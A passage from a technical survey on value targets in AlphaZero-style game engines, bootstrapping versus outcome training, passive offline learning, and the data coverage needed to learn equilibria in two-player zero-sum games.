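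### Targets that contain value estimates

Some engines replace the final result with a value from the search. Moerland, Broekens and colleagues (2018), in *A0C*, adapted AlphaZero to continuous actions, such as the force applied to a pendulum. Their value target is the highest action value at the root of the search:

target = max Q(s,a)

Moerland and colleagues trained the value head on the maximum Q(s,a) from the search instead of final returns, which are unbiased but noisy. This target is bootstrapped, because Q(s,a) combines the rewards along the simulated lines with the network's estimates where those lines stop. They took the maximum instead of an average weighted by visits because many lines in their small searches were exploratory and would have distorted the average. They tested this only on swinging up a pendulum.

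Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, dispensed with tree search during training altogether. Their method looks one move ahead:

target = max [R(s,a) − γV(s′)]

R is the result if the move ends the game and zero otherwise. The minus sign is there because the opponent moves in s′. On Connect Four and a small version of Hex, where perfect solvers can check every value, the method learned more accurate values than an AlphaZero baseline with the same number of training positions. The new method also chose its training moves differently, playing randomly 30% of the time, so the target may not account for all of the difference in accuracy.

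Between these extremes, an engine can use an estimate from several moves later. Board games give no reward before the end, so a target that looks n moves ahead is simply the value estimate at that point, with the sign adjusted for the player to move. If the game ends within n moves, the target is z. An engine can also mix the result with a search value q:

target = w · z + (1 − w) · q

Suppose the search estimates a 99% chance of winning (q = 0.98) and the player loses. The target is −1 if it uses only the outcome, but mixing the outcome equally with q (w = 0.5) gives −0.01, or roughly an even chance. The mixed target is less noisy, but it weakens the correction when the search is wrong.

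KataGo trains mainly on final results, except in some unusual positions. In 2.5% of positions, it tries an alternative move drawn from its policy, with extra randomness 30% of the time, and searches the resulting position without playing the game out. It uses the search's estimated chance of winning as the value target and sets no ownership or score targets. Wu added these side positions to teach KataGo how to answer moves that a full search might not play. But if the search misjudges such a position, the value target contains the same error, because it isn't based on the result of a finished game.

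Even the game results that AlphaGo Zero trains on depend slightly on its own value estimates, because it resigns when those estimates fall below a threshold. The developers played 10% of games to the end to check these resignations, and set the threshold so that fewer than 5% of resignations were mistaken. KataGo doesn't resign in self-play, which Wu says gives less biased targets.

| Value-related target | What the network learns to predict | Bootstrapped? |
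|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero | Final result | No, apart from resigned games |
| KataGo, main games | Final result | No |
| KataGo, ownership and score | Final state of the board | No |
| KataGo, side positions | Search's estimated chance of winning | Yes |
| A0C | Highest action value at the root | Yes |
| Approximate value iteration | Best value one move ahead | Yes, unless the best move ends the game |

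## Whether training on game outcomes avoids the bootstrapping failure

Training on game outcomes prevents a wrong estimate from becoming a target for other estimates, but it doesn't correct the wrong estimate. In the three-state chain, the outcome targets for going forward depend only on the recorded reward, so the estimate of 3 for quitting, which was never tried, doesn't affect them.

| State | Action | True value | Learned from bootstrapped targets | Learned from outcomes |
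|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | forward | 0.81 | 2.43 | 0.81 |
| s2 | forward | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| s3 | forward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s3 | quit | 0 | 3 | 3 |

A greedy agent does equally badly with either set of estimates, because at s3 it compares 3 with 1 and quits. The results would differ if the log also contained episodes that stopped at s1 for an immediate reward of 1. An agent trained on outcome targets would correctly stop there, since 1 is more than 0.81. With bootstrapped targets, it would go forward because 2.43 is more than 1, and it would earn nothing.

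Outcome targets also prevent runaway growth. In the earlier one-weight network, bootstrapping made the logged action's estimate, w, grow by 8% per update. With the recorded return of 0 as a fixed target, w instead shrinks by 10% per update, and the unseen action's estimate, 2w, shrinks with it. If the recorded return were 1, w would settle at 1 and the unseen action's estimate at 2. That estimate of 2 might be wrong, but it would stop growing.

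### Two agents with the same data

In the Hopper experiments, one agent failed to learn from the same data that another agent learned from while collecting it. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) investigated how much of this failure bootstrapping causes. The researchers trained similar pairs of agents, mostly on Atari games, and both agents in each pair received the same batches of data in the same order. Only the "active" agent collected data, while the "passive" agent started from different random weights and acted only during tests.

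The agents used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning in which one network chooses the next action for the target and a delayed copy supplies that action's value. The active agent took 200 million steps per run. Passive agents generally learned much less than their partners across 57 Atari games and several simpler tasks. The active and passive networks tended to agree about the actions the active agent preferred and to agree less about the others. After 100 million steps, their preferred actions differed in more than 75% of the recorded states on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew during training.

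To isolate the effect of bootstrapping, Ostrovski and colleagues let the active agent's networks supply parts of the passive agent's targets.

| Who chooses the next action in the target | Who supplies its value | Passive agent's values compared with the active agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | Passive | Too high |
| Passive | Active | About equal |
| Active | Passive | Too low |
| Active | Active | About equal |

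In the last row, both agents trained on the same data with the same targets, and the active agent learned to play well from them. The passive agent no longer overestimated values, but it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Overestimation that spreads through the targets therefore can't be the main cause of its failure. The targets apply only to recorded actions, so two networks can fit them equally well and still differ on actions that are rare in the data.

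### The failure without bootstrapping

Ostrovski and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the experiment, in which both agents started with the same weights. They trained one agent, copied it, and froze the original. The frozen original kept playing, and the copy trained on the resulting data. Although the copy started with the same good policy that produced this data, its scores fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

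They then changed how the copy learned. SARSA, which removes the maximum from the target, led to the same collapse. So did regression on the returns that the frozen agent actually obtained, which involves no bootstrapping. The network's error on the observed returns fell, but the policy that followed its highest estimates collapsed completely. A freshly initialised network also learned to predict the returns, but its policy never scored better than random play.

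This is the same failure as in the chain with outcome targets, but in a real network. The frozen agent took its preferred action nearly every time, so the data contained little evidence about the alternatives. An occasional overestimate of one of them was enough to change the copy's behaviour.

Gulcehre and colleagues also found that learning directly from observed returns worked poorly on offline Atari data. Their SARSA-style method did considerably better. Both methods avoid evaluating unseen actions during training, so noise in the returns may explain part of the result.

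In other tandem experiments, passive agents came closer to their partners' performance when the active agent took more random actions. Randomness in the game itself made no substantial difference, as one would expect, since it adds no new actions to the data. A larger store of past data mostly delayed the failure, and extra training on the same data made it worse. Training the passive agent partly on its own play helped most. The performance gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of the agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

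*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) extends this finding to groups of agents that pool their data. It attributes the groups' poor performance to the small share of the data that each agent generates, and tests this with tandem pairs in which the passive agent generates a fixed percentage of the data.

The network also affects how well a passive agent learns. When a passive agent used its partner's lower layers and trained only the last layer, it played as well as its partner. In another test, the researchers trained the passive network to match the active network's estimates for every action, including those not taken. This greatly reduced the gap between the two agents but didn't close it in every game. The evidence on network size is unclear because the paper's main text and appendix describe opposite effects of width and depth.

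Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that bootstrapping "plays an amplifying, rather than causal role", and that the failure comes from inadequate data combined with a network that extrapolates wrongly. Their regression experiment supports this well for the failure they studied, but it doesn't show that bootstrapping is harmless whenever the data are good. In the toy task with hundreds of successive decisions described earlier, bootstrapped values accumulated large errors even though the dataset covered every state.

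Unlike Go engines, these Atari agents chose actions without looking ahead and faced no opponent trying to exploit them. Still, a Go engine's search compares moves by evaluating the positions they lead to, so an overrated position can mislead the engine much as an overrated action misleads an Atari agent. During self-play, the engine has the same advantage as an active agent, because all of its data come from its own play. It loses that advantage when an opponent makes moves that the engine would not have made for either side.

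### Fitting error and play error

An outcome-trained value head learns to predict the results of the engine's own games, which can differ from the results of perfect play. In their work on the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues said they would ideally have estimated the value under perfect play, but they instead estimated the value for their strongest policy as an approximation.

Let v(s) be the value head's estimate and v\*(s) the value under perfect play. Let V_self(s) be the average result when the engine plays both sides from s. Adding and subtracting V_self(s) splits the total error into two parts:

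v(s) − v\*(s) = [v(s) − V_self(s)] + [V_self(s) − v\*(s)]

The left bracket is the fitting error, which measures how badly the value head predicts the engine's own results. The right bracket is the play error, which measures how far those results are from the results of perfect play.

Suppose a player's group looks safe, but the opponent has a winning capture. In self-play, the opponent finds the capture in 2% of games and loses the rest. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the player's label averages 0.98, while the true value is 0. A value head that outputs 0.98 fits the labels exactly but is 0.98 above the true value. A million more games of the same kind would not correct this error, because their labels would also average about 0.98.

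Training penalises the better answer of 0.01, which would have an average loss of about 6.8 on these games under KataGo's value term, compared with 0.15 for an output of 0.98.

The same wrong estimate can also come from missing data, or both problems can occur together:

| Situation | v | V_self | v\* | Fitting error | Play error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common position, engine rarely finds the capture | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
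| Missing position, engine would usually find the capture | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| Missing position, engine would rarely find the capture | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 | −0.08 | 0.98 |

Self-play games from the position in the second row would soon correct the estimate. Games from the position in the third row would at first make the estimate slightly worse, raising it from 0.90 to 0.98, and would improve it only once the engine learned to make the capture. Extrapolation error, as used here, is part of the fitting error, because that part depends on whether the value head had relevant results to learn from.

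Exploration adds to the play error. Suppose a player can force a win with seven exact moves or take an immediate draw worth 0.5. If exploration replaces each exact move with a losing one 10% of the time, the winning line succeeds with probability 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48. A value head that fits these results ranks the draw higher, although an engine that always played the exact moves would win.

In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers (2021) showed that AlphaZero's outcome target didn't lead to the best policy in a problem small enough to store in a table, but a new target based on greedy play did. A table stores each value separately, so wrong generalisation between positions can't explain the result. The new target and two others that use search values also outperformed the outcome target on Connect Four and the board game Breakthrough.

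Willemsen and colleagues call the outcome target biased, whereas Moerland and colleagues call it unbiased, because they judge it by different standards. Game results are unbiased samples of how games end when the engine explores, but biased estimates of how games would end without exploration. Willemsen and colleagues describe this bias as permanent, unlike the bias from poor initial estimates in bootstrapping, which can fade during training.

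Fitting error is easier to check than play error, because checking it requires only the results of the engine's own games. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, tested four modified versions of AlphaZero that start many of their self-play games from stored positions instead of the opening position. On 9×9 Go, the mean squared difference between the value estimate and the game's result, both on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.293 for AlphaZero and between 0.214 and 0.241 for the modified versions. The modified versions won 64% to 67% of their games against AlphaZero.

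Starting later in the game provides more varied positions and shortens the games, so the modified versions completed about twice as many games per training step. The experiment doesn't show whether the variety or the extra games helped more. Each program also predicted the results of its own games, and some programs' games may have been easier to predict. A program can score low on this test and still have a large play error, because both its estimates and its results could reflect the same missed capture.

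### How value estimates influence their own labels

A game's final result contains no value estimate, but earlier estimates can affect which result occurs, because the value head guides the search that chooses the moves. Trudeau and Bowling note that the search improves the policy only if its value estimates are accurate enough. Better moves then produce more informative results, but if the estimates are too inaccurate, the engine may avoid the moves that would expose the mistake.

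A simple example shows how both outcomes can arise. Suppose a player who is behind has a 10% chance of winning with quiet moves. The player could instead start an attack, which wins if completed but leaves only a 5% chance if abandoned. If the engine completes the attack 2% of the time, starting it wins

0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.9%

of the games. The value head learns to predict 6.9%, so the search prefers quiet moves and the engine gets little practice at attacking. If the engine completed the attack 10% of the time, starting it would win 14.5% of the games. The search would then favour the attack, and more games would include it. The turning point in this example is a completion rate of about 5.3%. Below that rate, the engine's results discourage the attack even though a player who could complete it should always start it.

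The loop can also keep a position out of the data. A player that overrates its own chances in an unfamiliar position will steer the game there if it can, and the result will correct the estimate. If only the opponent can steer there, the correction may never occur, because in self-play the same network evaluates the position for the opponent, who therefore underrates its own chances and avoids it.

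The errors that survive self-play may therefore tend to be overestimates of a player's chances in positions that its opponent would have to choose. This could help explain why KataGo overestimated its own chances in the positions that an adversary led it into. This is an inference from how self-play works, though, and random exploration can still produce such positions.

### Whether this is the same failure as bootstrapping

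The two loops are arguably the same failure. In both, an estimate helps determine the target that training later compares it with, so a low training loss may show only that the system's estimates are consistent with each other. More training of the same kind may not help. New evidence would, such as a trial of the overrated action or a game against an opponent who makes the missed capture.

Training on game outcomes differs from bootstrapping more than it resembles it. A game result is always a real win, loss or draw, while a bootstrapped target can exceed any possible return and keep growing. If a self-play game happens to include the winning capture, its result is a correct label no matter how wrong the value head's estimate was. Repeated training on a bootstrapped target copied from a wrong estimate does not correct the error.

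An outcome-trained value head can change its future labels only by changing which moves the engine plays in self-play, whereas a Q-learner can spread an error through a fixed dataset without acting at all. Training the value head on the results of a fixed set of games would remove the self-play loop, but the errors already in those results would remain.

The remedies also differ. Pessimism about unfamiliar positions would not help with the group whose labels average 0.98, because that position is familiar and the average comes from many games. The engine has to learn to find the capture, for example by searching more deeply or by playing against an opponent who already knows it. It is therefore more accurate to say that self-play can confirm an engine's mistakes than that training on outcomes is a form of bootstrapping.

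### Bootstrapped and outcome targets in the same games

Boige and colleagues found in September 2026 that replacing AlphaZero's outcome targets with bootstrapped ones improved its values, so bootstrapping is not always harmful. They used approximate value iteration, which sets its target by looking one move ahead. They had reason to expect divergence, because the method combines bootstrapping, a neural network and data from a policy other than the one it evaluates. But none of their 20 runs on Connect Four or 20 runs on 7×7 Hex diverged.

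In both Connect Four and Hex, the new method's values were more accurate than the AlphaZero baseline's, even when the baseline used 512 visits per move. Both methods used the same main network design and the same number of updates. The new method also played well using these values. In matches scored from −1 to 1, it scored −0.09 against the 512-visit baseline in Connect Four and 0.38 in Hex. It evaluated at most 7 positions per move in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

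Boige and colleagues then kept AlphaZero's search and policy head but replaced its value estimates with the new method's. This reduced the number of games in which AlphaZero spoiled a position against a perfect opponent. They ran a similar test on Othello and 9×9 Go with MiniZero, an existing AlphaZero-style program. The new values made MiniZero stronger at 200 visits per move, but the new method was weaker than MiniZero when it looked only one move ahead.

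Part of the advantage may come from exploratory moves in the games that supplied the baseline's labels, because the study compared the learned values with those of perfect play. The one-move target takes the best available move at each step, so a random move doesn't directly lower the values of earlier positions. The study didn't separate this effect from the noise in game results. The main test positions also came from random play, which may have favoured the new method, since it made many random moves in training.

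On a set of artificial games, Boige and colleagues reduced the number of training updates because too many made learning less stable. They didn't test chess or full-size Go. Their method kept collecting new games, so it could play moves it overrated and learn from the consequences. The results therefore don't show that bootstrapping would be safe on a fixed set of games.

Boige and colleagues suggest that alternating between players may help keep the estimates stable. The target for a position uses the negative of the next position's value, so overestimating the next position's value leads to underestimating the current one. Suppose every position has five equally good moves with fresh random errors in their estimates, so that choosing the highest adds a bias of 1.16 at each step, as in the earlier example. For a single agent without discounting, the bias would reach 11.6 after ten steps.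 In a two-player game, each step subtracts the previous bias from 1.16, so the bias alternates between 1.16 and 0.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. The cancellation it describes applies to the bias from choosing among noisy estimates, and would not remove an error shared by all the next positions. If the value head scores every next position as if a doomed group were safe, the target for the current position will contain the same error, whichever player is to move.

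## What logged games must cover before an equilibrium can be learned

In 2020, Levine and colleagues had no guarantee for learning from fixed datasets, but one existed by the end of 2021, at least for single-agent problems. Cui and Du (2022) recount in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that a pessimistic learner in this setting needs only data that cover one optimal policy, because it can identify a good policy without determining how bad the others are.

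This is not enough in a game, because a strategy is judged by its result against the opponent's best reply, and games between two equilibrium players contain few replies from outside the equilibrium. *Offline Equilibrium Finding* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) ran several single-agent offline algorithms on game logs and found that opponents could heavily exploit the resulting strategies. Each algorithm had optimised its player against the behaviour in the log, but a real opponent can play differently.

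### Three levels of coverage

In the games that Cui and Du study, the first player picks an action a and wants a high total reward, while the second picks b and wants a low one. Let μ be the first player's strategy, ν the second player's, and (μ\*, ν\*) an equilibrium. For each step of the game, d(s,a,b) is the probability that μ and ν lead to state s and then choose a and b there. D(s,a,b) is the same probability for whoever produced the log. The log covers the pair (μ, ν) if the density ratio

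d(s,a,b) / D(s,a,b)

is finite for everything the pair might do. A ratio of 100 means that a situation is 100 times rarer in the log than in games between μ and ν, so the learner needs more games to judge it.

Cui and Du compare three conditions. The last column applies them to a one-step game in which each player has three actions and neither player randomizes at equilibrium.

| Condition | What the log must cover | Action pairs |
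|---|---|---|
| Single-strategy coverage | The equilibrium (μ\*, ν\*) | 1 of 9 |
| Unilateral coverage | μ\* against every ν, and ν\* against every μ | 5 of 9 |
| Uniform coverage | Every action pair in every state | 9 of 9 |

In a table of the nine pairs, the five that unilateral coverage requires form a cross centred on the equilibrium. The unilateral concentrability, C\*, is the largest density ratio in the cross. If the log contains only these five pairs, in equal numbers, each has a probability of 1/5 and C\* is 5. If the log includes some deviation only very rarely, C\* can be huge, though still finite.

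### Two games that no log can tell apart

Cui and Du prove that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough in general. Their proof uses two one-step games that differ in a single reward:

| Action pair | In the log? | Reward in game 1 | Reward in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1, b1 | yes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| a1, b2 | yes | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a2, b2 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a2, b1 | no | 0 | 1 |

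In game 1, the equilibrium is (a1, b1), because the first player would lower the reward to 0 by switching to a2, and the second player would raise it to 0.5 by switching to b2. In game 2, the equilibrium is (a2, b2), because switching to a1 would lower the reward to 0.5 and switching to b1 would raise it to 1.

The log covers both equilibria, so it satisfies single-strategy coverage in either game. It lacks only one of the three pairs that unilateral coverage requires. But the two games produce identical logs, so a learner must return the same answer in both, however many records it has.

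The usual measure of error is the duality gap, the sum of the exploitability of the two players' strategies. If the learner answers (a1, b1), the gap is 0 in game 1 and 0.75 in game 2, and the reverse holds for (a2, b2). Choosing each action half the time gives a gap of 0.25 in both games, the smallest worst-case gap any answer can achieve.

The missing pair is not an equilibrium in either game, so two perfect players would never produce it. But its reward determines whether a2 is a mistake.

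The proof also works if the players move in turn, as in Go, with the first player moving first. After a2, the log contains only the reply b2, which gives the first player 0.75, so a2 looks excellent. But in game 1, the reply b1 refutes it. The smallest gap a learner can guarantee in both games is then 2/9 instead of 1/4, and more data still can't reduce it.

### Pessimism on behalf of both players

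Unilateral coverage is also sufficient. Cui and Du show this with an algorithm called pessimistic Nash value iteration, which keeps a low and a high estimate of every value. It works backwards from the last step of the game:

1. It divides the log into H parts, one for each step, so that errors at different steps are independent.
2. For each state and action pair, it estimates the reward and the probabilities of the next states from the records.
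3. It adds the value of the next state to the reward, then subtracts a margin to get the low estimate and adds the same margin to get the high one. It also keeps both within the range of possible returns.
4. In each state, it solves two small games, one with the low estimates as payoffs and one with the high estimates. Their equilibrium values become the state's low and high values for the step before.
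5. It gives the first player the equilibrium strategy from the low games and the second player the one from the high games.

Each player therefore plans as if every uncertain reward will turn out badly for it. The margin is

4 · √(H² · ι / N(s,a,b))

where N(s,a,b) is the number of relevant records and ι is a logarithmic term that depends on the size of the game and the permitted chance of failure. For a one-step game with two actions each and a 5% chance of failure, ι is about 4.4. The margin is then 0.84 after 100 records and 0.084 after 10,000.

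In the two-game example, the algorithm sets the unlogged reward to 0 in its low estimate and 1 in its high estimate. With enough records of the other pairs, the low estimate matches game 1 and the high estimate matches game 2. The first player therefore chooses a1 and the second chooses b2. The first player is guaranteed at least 0.25 and the second concedes at most 0.75, but the duality gap is 0.5 whichever game they are playing.

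The proof of sufficiency shows why the log must contain every deviation. The first player's shortfall is at most twice the sum of the margins that would arise if μ\* played against the second player's strategy from the low games. Nobody knows that strategy in advance, but unilateral coverage includes μ\* against every opponent, so these margins shrink as the log grows.

For a game with S states, A and B actions for the two players, and n logged games, the duality gap is at most of the order of

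√(C\* · S · A · B · H⁵ / n)

leaving out logarithmic factors. Halving the bound takes four times as many games. A refined version of the algorithm reduces H⁵ to H³, which for a ten-step game means 100 times fewer games for the same bound. If the players move in turn, the factor A · B disappears as well, because such games always have an equilibrium without randomness. The refined bound then matches the best possible one, up to logarithmic factors.

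### Fewer games, and coverage by resemblance

Later work reduced the amount of data required more than it changed what the data must cover. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2022) estimate the game from the log and solve it with pessimistic values. When both players move at once, with A and B actions available to them, the method needs samples in proportion to A + B instead of A · B. With 200 actions each, that factor is 400 instead of 40,000. They also prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

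These bounds treat every state separately, so a record of one state provides no information about another. A Go network is useful because it generalises, and some theories allow for this. Working at the same time as Cui and Du, Zhong and colleagues proposed a similar condition for games whose values are linear functions of known features. Zhang, Bai and Jiang (2023), in *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, extend the idea to any specified set of candidate value functions. They measure how large a candidate's error could be in a situation if its error on the log is small, rather than how often the situation occurs in the log. This measure is never larger than the density ratio. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) also measures coverage by features, and its coefficient is never larger than the one for separate states and actions.

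This gives a more precise account of what it could mean for training games to contain something "similar enough" to a new position. In the earlier two-feature example, the training data did not cover (8, 1) even in this weaker sense, but one record with different values for x₁ and x₂ would have been enough. These guarantees assume that the set of candidates contains a good approximation of the true values and is limited enough for the log to narrow down. Nobody has shown that this holds for a large Go network in unusual positions.

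Zhang and colleagues also show that the log needn't cover every deviation equally well. Their algorithm gives each candidate pair of strategies a low estimate of its value and each deviation from it a high one. It then chooses the pair with the smallest gap between its own low estimate and the highest estimate among its deviations. Once a few records show that a deviation is bad, its high estimate drops below the equilibrium's value, and a more exact estimate makes no difference.

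A three-by-three game illustrates this. The equilibrium pair has probability p₁ in the log, and each of the four pairs in which only one player deviates has a much smaller probability, p₂. To achieve a gap of ε, the earlier analysis requires about 1/(p₂ε²) records, while the newer analysis requires about the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, the requirement falls from 10 million records to 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The deviations still have to occur often enough for the learner to reject them. The algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest because it has to compare all the candidate strategies.

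### Why pessimism matters more when results tie

Li and colleagues studied learners that build a model of the game from the log and then solve the model without any pessimism. They found that such a learner may fail even with unilateral coverage. A small example in the spirit of their proof shows the problem:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 |
| a2 | −1 | not in the log (actually 1) |

The pair (a1, b1) is an equilibrium, and the log covers every pair in which at least one player plays their equilibrium action. If the model predicts −1 for the missing reward at (a2, b2), b2 looks just as safe as b1, so the second player may choose it. The first player can then reply with a2 and win 1. A pessimistic second player would assume the worst about the missing reward and choose b1.

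The failure requires b1 and b2 to tie against a1. If b2 had been worse, no guess about the missing reward would have made the second player choose it. Li and colleagues prove that unilateral coverage is enough for their learner if the game the log describes has only one equilibrium. Otherwise, it needs uniform coverage. Their experiments fit this result, as the model-based learner did best on logs of random play and worst on logs of equilibrium play.

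In a Go position, many moves often tie for best, because all moves that preserve a win have the same true value if only winning counts. An AlphaZero-style engine also resembles this learner more than it resembles pessimistic Nash value iteration, because its value head does not lower its estimate for an unfamiliar position to account for the lack of data. The engine may therefore choose a move that wins against every reply in its training games but loses to a reply missing from them. This is an inference from the theory, since Li and colleagues focused on games with hidden information, such as poker.

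### Results from 2025 and 2026

Logs of perfect play are a particularly poor source of deviations. In *Learning Equilibria from Data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) consider a learner that sees the moves of two experts playing an equilibrium but not the rewards. They prove that for any such learner there is a game in which the duality gap stays at or above 1/(1 − γ), even if the learner has unlimited data and knows how states change. Some states arise only if both players depart from the equilibrium, so the experts never reach them. If the learner copies the experts imperfectly, an opponent can lead it into those states.

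An opponent can reach positions missing from the logged games by playing bad moves. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) bases a lower bound on an opponent that deviates "irrationally", meaning that an equilibrium player could punish the deviation. A learner trained on equilibrium play may not know how to punish it. Similarly, KataGo lost to a program that itself lost to a novice.

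Freihaut and colleagues avoid the problem by letting the learner query the experts' choices in new states. Their first algorithm computes a best response to the current strategy and queries the experts in the states reached by playing against that response. The second searches for states where the learner and the experts might choose differently. In the game from the proof, copying the log failed and the second algorithm succeeded. However, the guarantees require many more queries as the permitted gap shrinks. Halving the gap multiplies the required number by 16 for the first algorithm and by 256 for the second.

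Other recent work replaces explicit pessimism with a penalty for departing from a reference policy. In Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, each player's best reply has the form

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(η · estimated value)

where a smaller η means a stronger penalty. In the earlier chain, the estimates were 3 for quitting and 1 for going forward. If the reference policy quits 0.1% of the time, η = 1 raises that to only 0.7%, but η = 5 raises it to 96%. The penalty therefore excludes an action completely only if the reference policy never takes it.

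In return, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n, so reducing it tenfold takes 10 times the data instead of 100. Chen and colleagues still assume unilateral coverage, as does *Beyond Pessimism* (2026), which studies a similar method. Their guarantee is also for a modified game, in which the opponent faces the same kind of penalty. A real adversary faces no penalty for strange moves, so the gap can be larger in the original game than in the modified one.

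*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies one-step games, such as auctions, in which each player knows something that the other doesn't. Liu and colleagues prove that for a fixed strategy, the largest density ratio is the same whether or not the opponent sees everything. By this measure, games with hidden information don't need less data, even though a player who knows less has fewer ways to deviate.

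Hidden information affects the coefficient because it changes which strategies form an equilibrium. In one family of games where each player has K possible private types, the coefficient is 4K with hidden information and 4K² without it, or 40 and 400 for K = 10. With other logs, hidden information can make the coefficient larger. The learner also needs a log that records both players' private information, which an auction platform might have but a bidder would not.

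### Counting the required lines in a game tree

A deterministic game with alternating turns illustrates how much unilateral coverage requires. If every position offers b moves, the game lasts d moves, and different sequences of moves never lead to the same position, there are bᵈ final positions.

If the first player follows an equilibrium strategy without randomness, only the second player's moves can vary. They vary at ⌊d/2⌋ turns (d/2 rounded down), so the log needs b^⌊d/2⌋ lines of play. If the second player follows its equilibrium strategy and the first player's moves vary, the log needs b^⌈d/2⌉ lines, with d/2 rounded up. The line in which both follow the equilibrium belongs to both sets, so the total is

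b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

For b = 10 and d = 8, this is 10,000 + 10,000 − 1 = 19,999 of 100 million final positions, or 0.02%. For b = 2 and d = 2, it is three of four. The log in the two-game proof also had three of four final positions, but the learner needed the missing one in both games.

The same number occurs in alpha-beta search, a classical method for solving games that skips moves which can't affect the result. If it always examines the best move first, it visits exactly this many final positions, which form its minimal tree. One set of lines in this tree proves that the first player can get at least the value of the game, and the other proves that the second player can stop them from getting more.

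Two strong, similar players rarely produce most of these lines. In the example with b = 10 and d = 8, suppose both players choose the equilibrium move 90% of the time and otherwise pick one of the other nine at random. About 43% of their games follow the equilibrium throughout. But in 13,122 of the 19,999 required lines, one player deviates at all four of its turns while the other never does. Each such line has a probability of

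(0.9 × 0.1/9)⁴ = 0.01⁴

which is one in 100 million. The table compares this with other ways of producing the log.

| Who plays the logged games | Chance of one such line per game |
|---|---|
| Two players who choose the equilibrium move 90% of the time | 1 in 100 million |
| Two players who choose it 99% of the time | 1 in 680 billion |
| Two players who move at random | 1 in 100 million |
| An equilibrium player against a random one, with sides alternating | 1 in 20,000 |

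Games between better players contain fewer of these lines, because neither player deviates often. A match between one player who always replies correctly and another who tries everything produces them far more efficiently. But arranging that match requires an equilibrium player, which is what the log was meant to find. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) makes the same objection to unilateral coverage as a condition, since nobody can check whether a log satisfies it without already knowing the equilibrium.

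Exact coverage is impossible for a game the size of Go, since the formula gives more than 10²³⁰ lines with b = 200 and d = 200. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that large games never have full unilateral coverage. Among strategies that appear hard to exploit, its method favors those that the data make more certain to be so.

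### How far the theorems apply to game engines

The theorems concern a learner that doesn't know the rules and can't collect more data. A Go engine knows the rules and produces its own games, so the impossibility proof doesn't apply to it directly. An engine could tell the two games apart by playing a2 and b1 once. In Go, which results are missing therefore depends on computing time and on which games the engine plays.

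The sample bounds don't transfer either. For the tree with 10 moves per position and depth 8, the refined bound for alternating moves requires about 10¹⁶ games to guarantee a gap of 0.1, even if the log contains the needed lines equally often. A program that knows the rules could examine all 100 million final positions instead. The bound is much larger because it allows for chance events and unknown transitions and treats every state separately.

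In the proof, unilateral coverage is "necessary" only in the sense that no method can succeed in every game without it. A method may still succeed in a particular game. For example, a network that generalises well could learn the right reply to a deviation missing from its training games. Even full coverage of positions would not guarantee correct values if the recorded results came from players who both missed the same capture.

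The theorems still indicate that the positions in an engine's training games should resemble those that arise when the engine plays well and its opponent plays anything.

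## Value errors measured in rarely visited positions

If missing data cause value errors, an engine's estimates should be worst in positions that its training games seldom reached. Checking this requires the true values, which nobody can compute for most Go positions. In smaller games that have been solved, researchers can compare an engine's estimates with the results of perfect play.

### Every position in tic-tac-toe

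Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, trained AlphaZero engines on tic-tac-toe for 500,000 games with 25 visits per move. The engines soon played optimally against a perfect opponent. The researchers then calculated the squared difference between the value head's estimate and the true value for every legal position, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win.

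The largest possible error on this scale is 4. An estimate for a drawn position can't have an error above 1, so any larger error means the network favoured the wrong player in a position that was really won or lost. One cluster of errors was above 1 and another was above 3.5. In a won position, an error above 3.5 requires an estimate below −0.87, which corresponds to a winning chance below about 6%. The value head therefore rated the wrong result as almost certain in some positions, even though the engine played perfectly with search.

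Grupen and colleagues also plotted the errors against how often training had visited each position, and found the largest errors in positions it had rarely or never visited. Such positions remained after 500,000 games because good players keep repeating the same few lines. Tic-tac-toe has only 5,478 legal positions, so the games could have visited each one more than 450 times if the visits had been spread evenly.

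The average error they report for generalisation is 1.44. A network that called every position a draw would have an average error of at most 1, so AlphaZero's value head did worse than a constant guess. The image classifiers described earlier often reverted to an average on unfamiliar inputs, but the value head did not.

A second version of AlphaZero started every tic-tac-toe training game from a random legal position, so every position appeared many times in its training data. It made no errors above 3, while the ordinary version made such errors in about 4% of positions. This makes it unlikely that the errors arose because rare positions are harder to judge or because the network was too small to fit them all. The result also suggests that play error was small, since a short search finds most winning moves in such a short game. Missing data therefore account for nearly all of the confident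 mistakes in tic-tac-toe.

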